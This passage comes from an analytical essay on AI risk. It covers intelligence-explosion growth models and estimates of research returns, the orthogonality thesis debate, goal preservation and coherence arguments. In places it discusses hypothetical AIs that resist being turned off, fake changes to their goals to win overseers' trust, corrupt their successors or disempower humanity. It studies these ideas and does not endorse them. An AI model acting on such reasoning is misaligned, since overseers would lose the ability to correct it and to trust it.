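Each doubling of research effort then gives $r$ doublings of quality. Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware. If quality doubles, so does the amount of research done per month, which means that effort accumulates at a rate proportional to $A$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{r}$$

The time $I$ takes to double is proportional to $I^{1-r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows ten doublings of $I$, assuming for illustration that the first takes six months.

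| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Gain in software quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 15 years | 128-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years | about 4,100-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.1 years | about 520,000-fold |

Research gets harder in every row. With $r$ at 1.2, each doubling of quality takes about 78% more research than the last. But the AI workforce is twice as productive after each doubling, so the next one takes about 11% less time than the last. Diminishing returns therefore slow progress only if $r$ is below 1, and even then they do not stop it.

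When $r$ is above 1, the doublings become so short that quality reaches infinity in a finite time, just under four years if $r$ is 1.2. Nobody seems to expect this, and the model has to break down before then, if only because computers have physical limits.

Ord adds that each generation of improvements takes time. Infinite growth by a definite date would require the time per generation to shrink towards zero. That seems very unlikely, since frontier training runs can now take three months or more.

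Growth can still be faster than exponential when every generation takes equally long. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of the current level of ability, so ability starts at 1 and rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. At six months per generation, this takes two and a half years and gives people several chances to pause and examine the latest system, but the last step multiplies ability by about 1,800. A minimum time between generations is therefore only partly reassuring, because what people learned from one system might not apply to the next.

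### Estimates of r

In this model, the future of AI software depends heavily on whether $r$ is above or below 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compares the growth of software efficiency in several areas of AI with the growth of research effort, and estimates that $r$ is between 1 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this estimate with a new one and with others by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025).

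| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | computing power needed to run AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

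Every range except the one for language models includes 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if Ho and Whitfill's central values were right, AI did all the research and there were no other obstacles, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months.

One input to that calculation looks odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would multiply the pace of progress by about 2.6, even though researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists usually assume that the pace would at most double. With that assumption and the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, so the conclusion still holds. But the odd input is a sign of how noisy the data are.

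Ho and Whitfill put little trust in their own estimates. They measured research effort partly by counting published papers, but a count of language-model papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came from computer vision. Correcting for this might raise $r$. On the other hand, computing power grew quickly over the period, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps a great deal in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. With fixed hardware, $r$ could therefore be lower than the historical record suggests.

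The most damaging problem is that AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to think of ideas. Ho and Whitfill guess that companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power. If that share reflects how much computing power contributes to research, adding AI researchers without adding hardware has only a third of the effect. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the other estimates also fall below 1.

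This large penalty rests on a single assumption about how labour and computing power combine. If researchers can learn what works at full scale from small experiments, the penalty should be much smaller. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this assumption directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover.

Most of these models treat progress as an increase in the number of AI researchers rather than in how good they are. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little.

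Tadepalli tries to address this by separating two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much of that work each unit of computing power can do. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its share with very little computing power, and progress would be limited by the tasks left to people. If only capability improved, the same computers would have to cover more and more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

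To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 50% success. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still requires people. The estimated returns are 3.45 on capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 on efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Estimates this close to the threshold make it hard to justify much confidence in either direction.

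### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the claim that recursive self-improvement will make the general intelligence of AI systems grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that this will bring about a discontinuity in human history. This claim is more ambitious than the conclusions of most of these models. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim requires very strong evidence, and finds the evidence thin. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up all the others, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources behind it, as in chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in playing strength.

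Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to make the case for an intelligence explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design things. He thinks many of Bostrom's examples of rapid improvement are plausible descriptions of an explosion but give no reason to expect one.

The objection that ideas get harder to find succeeds only if $r$ is below 1, because the growth model already allows for that difficulty. The objection about slow parts of a process has held up better, and the need for experiments is probably the best example of such a part. Thorstad's distinction between intelligence and design ability also identifies a real gap, because most estimates of $r$ concern efficiency, and a system can become a thousand times cheaper to run without becoming any more intelligent.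 A defender can reply that efficiency is enough for the collective route to superintelligence, but that is not quite the claim Good and Chalmers made.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, respond partly by presenting evidence for strong growth and partly by falling back on a weak version of the hypothesis, which they argue is much easier to defend than the strong version and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive improvement could credibly produce safety-relevant changes in a short time. This seems right, since a burst of progress that lasts only two years could still leave people with systems they don't understand.

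### How much AI research AI already does

Until recently there was little data on whether AI could contribute much to AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate by Marina Favaro and P. Wright, who sorted the company's model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code grew from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

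The company reported these figures about itself, and its own models produced the ratings. The figures are also a poor measure of speed. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and at no cost, gave no help with the other 74%, and people spent the time they saved on that remainder. If research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output would rise by about 35%. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with tasks it cannot do alone, but a 26% share does not come close to implying a tenfold acceleration.

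AI systems have also produced better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety, and can sometimes predict more accurately which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware or more people, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. If the trend in task length continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people several months.

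### Reaching superintelligence at all, and reaching it too fast

The claim that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence is separate from the claim that this would happen too fast for people to notice and correct their mistakes. Most of the dispute over $r$ concerns speed. If $r$ were 0.7, AI software in the illustration above would still improve 128-fold in fifteen years without new hardware. Developers are also adding hardware, and large collectives might reach superintelligence even if individual systems stopped improving. To prevent superintelligence altogether, an obstacle would have to block all four routes, or governments would have to keep developers from pursuing them. Human-level AI therefore seems likely to lead to superintelligence eventually, but it is much less certain that it would do so within a year or two.

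Fewer parts of the risk argument depend on the claim about speed than people often suppose. The possibility premise requires only that ASI become feasible by the date the argument sets, and if that date is as distant as Carlsmith's 2070, even fairly slow growth could be enough. Whether a system would seek power depends on its goals and opportunities, which could be the same whether it took one year to build or twenty. The catastrophe premise is about how bad it would be if humanity lost control, which doesn't depend on speed either.

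The difficulty of aligning superintelligence depends partly on how quickly AI advances beyond human level. Speed is crucial if the problem is too little experience with slightly weaker systems, because it determines how much testing people can do between generations. If the problem is that people cannot judge work they do not understand, they would still face it eventually even if progress were slow.

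Whether one AI system could gain a decisive lead and disempower humanity depends on how fast AI progresses. A rival six months behind is only slightly weaker when progress is slow, but could be far too weak to compete during an intelligence explosion. AI systems could also disempower humanity by gradually becoming more powerful than it together, which doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

Speed also affects some defences more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so AI could speed up the two together.

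Recursive improvement carries a distinct risk even when it is slow. A misaligned system could deliberately corrupt the successor it helps build, and Ord warns that a single such system might corrupt every later system. More time between generations would give people a better chance of catching the corruption, but only if they could still understand how the AI was building its successor.

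## Whether a superintelligence could keep any goal it started with

If human-level AI leads to superintelligence, mistakes in the goals of the earlier systems could persist in the later ones or disappear along the way. Most people who worry about superintelligence accept the orthogonality thesis, so they reject the hope that greater intelligence would correct bad goals. That hope draws on the fact that people sometimes give up an ambition once they see that it is petty or cruel. A mind far beyond any person's might do this more reliably. If so, bad goals would be a danger mainly in systems of about human ability, and the risk argument would weaken as AI improved.

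### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) introduced the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, and a possible agent at nearly every point. One agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

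Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers expect more of a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday, and Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational, because he could still be an excellent planner. He similarly argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a superb planner might lack the faculty to grasp them.

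Stated this way, the thesis applies equally to a chess program, a human-level system and a superintelligence. But such a narrow sense of "intelligence" might no longer fit a system that can do everything people can do, and do it better.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the narrow sense does not fit. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises:

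- **Singularity claim:** people could realistically build a superintelligence, and they would not be able to control it.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities, which a superintelligence would have to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given goals without questioning those goals. General intelligence probably includes instrumental intelligence, but the argument would still be invalid because the orthogonality thesis would cover only the instrumental part.

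Using one meaning throughout would make the argument valid, so they try each meaning in turn.

People can weigh their goals against one another and drop some, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. If both premises are about general intelligence, a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. A defender of orthogonality who denies this would have to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Since people do reflect, revise and act, Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

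Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding means to its one goal, but it endangers nobody because its calculations cover only the Go board. Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the goals of AI systems, imagined a chess computer that works out that it would win more games with extra computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to turn it off. To reach that conclusion, the computer has to reason about more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out a fixed task, with a general, who has to keep redefining the task as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. In their view, only a system like the general could threaten humanity, and such a system could also assess which goals are worth having.

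Their main illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program. They list four thoughts that the risk argument seems to allow it and ten that it seems to rule out. Some of them are:

| Allowed | Ruled out |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
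| More power over the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world could cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

A system clever enough to have the thoughts on the left should also be clever enough to have those on the right, and Müller and Cannon consider the distinction between them arbitrary.

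Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If relativism is true, a system could not find a better goal by reflecting, and orthogonality could hold even for general intelligence. But "risk" would then only mean an outcome that the speaker dislikes, and someone who welcomed human extinction could not be mistaken. The second assumption is that a system might see that its goal is wrong and still lack the motivation to change it, as weak-willed people do. Müller and Cannon reply that this assumption would need its own defence, and that a system with no motivation at all might not be dangerous.

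They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they admit they could be wrong. They still think highly capable instrumental systems could do great damage if people design or use them badly. If they are right, bad goals are most dangerous in powerful but limited systems, and the danger falls once a system can question what it is doing.

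### Judging a new goal by the old one

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he goes through the four ways an intelligent agent might fail to improve its goals and quickly dismisses two. He argues that an AI that couldn't reflect on its goals would not, by definition, be a superintelligence. The idea of a superintelligence revising its goals without acting on them makes no sense to him, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

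That leaves the possibilities that it would not reflect on its goals, or that it would reflect and never revise them. A superintelligence would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, the ones it pursues only as means. Häggström thinks it might sometimes reconsider its final goals too, though how often could depend on its design. He expects those final goals to survive nearly every time. Suppose a system that wants only paperclips wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for deciding, and as it has not switched yet, the standard is still the number of paperclips. If its present goal is $U$ and the proposed one is $V$, it will switch only if

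$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{adopt } V] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U]$$

The agent uses its current goal, $U$, to judge both keeping $U$ and switching to $V$. It does not consider how good the switch would look afterwards by the standard of $V$. A paperclip maker that started to care about ecosystems would usually make fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and says it would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. He considers it more basic than survival for software, because a program's goal can still be pursued after one copy is lost, as long as whatever runs next has the same goal.

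The rule has exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maker. The captor threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, if the paperclip maker adopts its goal. The paperclip maker agrees at once because more paperclips will exist if it changes its goal than if it refuses.

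The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not rise above its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a system which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. This answer defends the stability of final goals partly by definition. Its drawback is that two systems, one with each of these goals, could make paperclips in exactly the same way for years, and nobody could tell them apart by watching.

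The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people do change their goals. Häggström attributes this to people not knowing clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, and so trying out different ones until something suits them. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. On that view, someone raised to make paperclips who later stops has given up only a means to something else, perhaps their parents' approval.

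Parenthood is a harder case. Bostrom points out that people decide to have a child expecting to love it later for its own sake, even if they do not particularly like children now. He suggests that they may already want to become people who care in that way. That could be true, but one can redescribe almost any change of goal as the result of a deeper goal, so the theory is hard to test on people. Human experience shows that generally intelligent beings can change their goals. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence causes the change, since many clever people keep strange or terrible goals all their lives.

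### Understanding a reason without caring about it

Häggström thinks the puzzle about AlphaGo+++ depends on an ambiguity in the word "accessible". A thought is *weakly accessible* to a system that can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the system can also conclude that it is true. Every thought in the table is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can think all of them. Strong accessibility depends on the facts, so greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

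One of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon list as inaccessible is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games won, this is false, and a superintelligent Go player will not believe it. If it means the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, it may well be true, and the system will know that. But Häggström sees no reason why the system should care, since its only goal is to win at Go.

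Müller and Cannon invited criticism of their paper online, and several critics argued that a system could understand other values without being swayed by them. In one critic's thought experiment, everyone you meet is an unconscious character in a simulation, and all the real people, including your children, will suffer for ever unless white wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe your opponent and go to great lengths to stay alive until the game was over. You would understand what people mean by an honourable victory, but that would not sway you. A system that cared only about Go would always have the same motivation to win, even without such a threat.

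The authors replied that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis means that an agent cannot consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. Bostrom's wording supports the critics, since his thesis is about which goals can go with intelligence, not which ideas an agent can consider. The authors also accepted that they had no theory of how goals are related, or of whether some goal must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything.

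Another critic brought up AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. AIXI is as general as an agent can be, and it never abandons its goal. The authors objected that AIXI cannot reason about its goals. That is true, but it supports the critic more, because it means very broad competence does not require such reasoning, at least for an agent with unlimited computing power. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also uses AIXI as an example, and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible as well.

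The comparison with the general has a similar weakness. A general who gives up a battle to win the war has taken a wider view of the means, but still wants to win the war. Likewise, a Go program that starts to reason about its electricity supply still has the goal of winning at Go. A system can be flexible enough to be dangerous while using all its reasoning to pursue one goal.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a broader definition of intelligence that includes the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and imagines AI systems that could dissent about final goals. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls that ability wisdom and treats it as separate from intelligence, so a system could be very intelligent but have very little wisdom. Under the broader definition, a paperclip maximiser would not be a superintelligence, but it would be just as good at engineering and strategy, and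 so just as dangerous.

### Whether moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence

Häggström concedes that his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that knew them would act on them. He calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maker would discover that its goal was wrong and give it up. His answer to Lindenfors would then be circular, because it assumes that a stable paperclip goal is possible. Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but he gives it some probability and accepts that this lowers the risk somewhat.

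Philosophers are divided on these claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which links moral judgement to motivation. If the two opinions were unrelated, roughly 27% of the specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

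Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Dung argues that even the strongest version would not protect us. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good advice, yet have no inclination to behave well. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's statements about right and wrong are genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply that the statement was insincere, but it would not rule out the killing.

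This reply seems right about internalism, but it leaves open a more practical possibility. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, systems that become generally intelligent would tend to become decent too, though a wicked superintelligence would still be possible. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions a similar observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. But psychopaths and scientists all have human brains, and most grew up among other people, so it is hard to know how much of the connection would remain in a mind without that background.

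People are the only known examples of human-level general intelligence, and they disagree about ethics and often do things they believe are wrong. If intelligence forces agents to be moral, it must do so only above the human level, and nobody has evidence about agents that intelligent yet.

Even a moral superintelligence might not be safe. If the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible, it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in his 2014 book, takes this possibility seriously enough to propose a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and almost everything else is used to produce pleasure.

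Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could think of an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place under the Tall Order. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of stable end points, each of which attracts the goals around it. Developers would then only have to start a system close enough to a good end point, which could be much easier than specifying its goals exactly. But a system that started with good goals near a bad end point could develop worse goals as it reflected.

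Reflection can undermine good goals as easily as bad ones. In Reid Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that an AGI would have the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values people gave it. They conclude that nobody can align such a system. They share Müller and Cannon's premise that general intelligence includes the ability to question goals, but they see that ability as a source of danger. Anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will reason its way out of bad goals should therefore explain why it would not also reason its way out of good ones. A moral realist can say that the reasoning leads towards the truth, but without moral realism the hope is much harder to defend.

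### When changing its goal would serve the goal

Bostrom lists several reasons unrelated to ethics why an agent might change its goals. Other agents may treat it better if they can see that its goals have changed. It may have a final goal of becoming a certain kind of agent. It may also discard part of a complicated goal to save memory.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the point about other agents. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice for helping it, but would gain nothing by rewarding her once she has helped. Alice foresees this and refuses, which leaves the AI worse off than if it could make a binding promise. If it could visibly rewrite its goals so that it hated breaking its word, Alice would help. This works only if the AI cares how others will treat it, they can at least partly observe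 its goals, and the change serves its old goals.

Miller and colleagues use such cases to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. *Strong orthogonality* means that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment. *Weak orthogonality* means that for almost any such combination there is some environment in which it is possible. Their examples count only against strong orthogonality, and how much they count depends on the competition:

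| The agent's situation | What happens to its goals |
|---|---|
| It is by far the most powerful agent around | It has no need to change them |
| It has to deal with a few other powerful agents | It probably changes them somewhat |
| It barely survives among many equals | It gives up almost everything except what helps it survive |

A human-level system is in the middle row, because people can turn it off or retrain it. Miller and colleagues tell a story in which a paperclip maker of human ability realises that its programmers would not believe a promise, so it rewrites its goals to give their wishes half the weight. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Faking the change, however, would have served its original goal even better. Such pressure therefore gives people some protection only if they can check a system's actual goals. A superintelligence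 with no rivals would be in the top row, because nobody could put this kind of pressure on it. Several superintelligences of similar strength would still have reasons to adapt their goals to one another, but not necessarily to people.

Such bargains can also go wrong for the agents that make them. In another example, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because the extra thumbtacks make the deal worthwhile under their mixed goal. The former paperclip maker ends up wanting to destroy paperclips, even though each change was rational under the goal it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could prevent this by refusing any later change that would be a loss under its original goal, but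 its allies would then trust it less.

### Whether trained systems have final goals

The argument for goal preservation assumes an agent with a definite final goal and the ability to protect it. Developers train today's systems rather than writing such goals into them, and whatever goals result have to be inferred from behaviour.

Dung sees some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding certain outcomes. A system can learn to collect more of almost any reward that is not too rare. Even large, sophisticated models can learn to pursue something as simple as a high score in a video game. A system's skill thus appears to be independent of its reward, which Dung thinks in effect sets its final goal. He leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, that would limit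 the goals a superintelligence could have. The argument has a further gap, because a system may learn to pursue something else that merely coincided with the reward in training.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the separation of intelligence and values. Animals evolved perception, learning and reasoning because these helped them survive, so knowing and valuing were never separate in them. A bitter taste, for example, is both a bad experience and a prediction of poison. Heylighen argues that any intelligence needs values to decide what to pay attention to. A chess game with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns could go in some $4 \times 10^{88}$ ways, far too many to examine. The real world has no limit on what could happen next, so a machine that tried to work out everything relevant to a single goal would never finish.

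Heylighen argues that language models avoid the problem because they learn what is relevant from human writing and absorb human values along with human knowledge. He sees zero chance that a language model would propose making paperclips from human flesh. He thinks these models have acquired preferences but no drives of their own. In his view, they would become dangerous mainly if people let them copy themselves with variations, since selection would then favour the copies that spread best.

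Heylighen is probably right that intelligence needs a sense of relevance, but that sense need not include human values. Chess has too many possible lines of play to examine them all, and AlphaZero learned which moves deserved attention from only the rules and the results of its own games. Human writing is also a mixed influence on a system that learns from it, since novels and court records describe plenty of murder and fraud. The objection is stronger against a superintelligence that calculates everything from one formula than against a system that learned from human writing first and was then rewarded for success at difficult tasks.

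A system without a settled final goal has nothing definite to preserve, and researchers can measure how consistently current systems pursue any goal. A system that wants to keep its goal may also be unable to. A human-level system that helped build its successor would have to give it the right goal, and might know no more about how to do that than its own developers did. Bostrom notes that when learning changes an agent's basic picture of the world, the agent may have to translate its goal into the new picture. For example, a system meant to satisfy people's wishes might need to decide whether simulated people count. Goals therefore seem most likely to change by accident between human level and superintelligence. A superintelligence would be better at keeping whatever goals it had by then, including any that had gone wrong on the way.

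### From possible goals to likely ones

Even a complete defence of orthogonality would not show that bad goals are likely. Someone could write an accounting program of any sophistication that adds up wrongly, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how often accounting programs do. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) also accepts that being able to build something is no reason to expect that anyone will, and offers separate arguments for expecting dangerous goals.

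Bostrom is also concerned because he thinks a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. He argues that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had almost identical brains, and that an artificial mind could differ from both much more than they differed from each other. How much it would differ depends on how people build it. Training on human writing and human feedback may make current systems more like people than Bostrom had reason to expect in 2012. Simple goals are easier to write down, but developers are not trying to build machines that want only to calculate pi.

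Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that training an AI does not let anyone predict what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that most things it could want would lead it to kill people. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* summarises this argument and criticises it for proving too much, because the same reasoning would apply to any descendants who differ from us, including human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that human descendants would inherit human brains, which would be a reason to expect AI to differ more. But their argument would then depend on how much training on human material makes up for the difference, which is a question about particular training methods and not about intelligence in general.

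*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more modest lesson from orthogonality, which is that a system's intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, whether human welfare or a dislike of power. Developers therefore should not be extremely confident before deployment that a very capable system has the goals they intended. The same applies to human-level AI, but people would have more chances to correct a human-level system that had the wrong goals.

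## Whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently

A bad goal does the most damage when a system pursues it consistently. The classical picture of superintelligence is an agent that works towards one outcome in everything it does and treats whatever is in the way as a problem to solve. People and current AI systems don't behave quite like that. If more capable systems are more goal-directed, meaning that their behaviour more consistently serves some outcome across situations, the risk argument is stronger for superintelligence than for human-level AI. If they aren't, a superintelligence might fail often, and sometimes terribly, without working against people for long.

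### The coherence argument

The main theoretical reason to expect consistency is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through trades it wants to make. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then the original apple for the banana and a penny. The agent ends up with the same apple and three fewer pennies, and it will accept the same trades again. Economists call this a money pump.

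John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what an agent with tidy preferences looks like. Suppose it can compare any two options, its preferences never run in a circle, a small enough change in the odds never reverses a strict preference, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which it prefers. Then there is a function $u$, its utility function, such that the agent prefers gamble $A$ to gamble $B$ exactly when

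$$\sum_x p_A(x)\,u(x) > \sum_x p_B(x)\,u(x)$$

where $p_A(x)$ is the chance that $A$ leads to outcome $x$. In other words, the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both argued that a capable system would notice its losses and repair the preferences that caused them, and so come to resemble such a maximiser. A more capable system would find more of these leaks, so the argument should apply best to superintelligence.

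The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that this reasoning fails to show that advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximiser. One difficulty is that an agent can avoid sure losses without having a utility function. For example, someone might be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, with or without a small bonus for the Paris job. They might swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, and then Rome for Paris without it, which leaves them worse off. They can prevent this without ranking the two jobs, by never accepting something worse than an option they have already given up.

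A money pump also requires someone to exploit the system's preferences. A human-level system with circular preferences would lose money quickly if it traded with thousands of clever people and programs. A superintelligence with no rivals would have nobody able to exploit it, although it could still waste resources by undoing its own work. So this kind of superintelligence, which worries people most, might face less outside pressure to be consistent than a human-level system would.

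Even perfect coherence would be little evidence of danger. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches forever perfectly maximises a function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. The risk argument depends on the system having a utility function about the state of the world, and is stronger if that function is hard to satisfy. Grace notes that an agent with easily satisfied goals, or one that cares only about the near future, may have no interest in controlling everything.

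### Between a thermostat and a maximiser

Grace's broader complaint is that people use "goal-directedness" to mean several different things. Customers will pay for a system that gets things done, and training may produce one, but neither demand nor training necessarily produces an agent that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal.

No physical system can maximise expected utility exactly, because the calculation is intractable. Grace therefore calls every real goal-directed system a "pseudo-agent" and imagines a range of them. The range starts with a thermostat, followed by a better one that also controls the windows. A system far along the range keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. People are somewhere in between. Grace thinks many useful systems could fall below people on this range,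 such as a household robot made of an enormous number of reflexes ("if the body is in the hallway, move north"). It could tidy a house reliably, but would not look for strange new ways to tidy or try to make itself more coherent.

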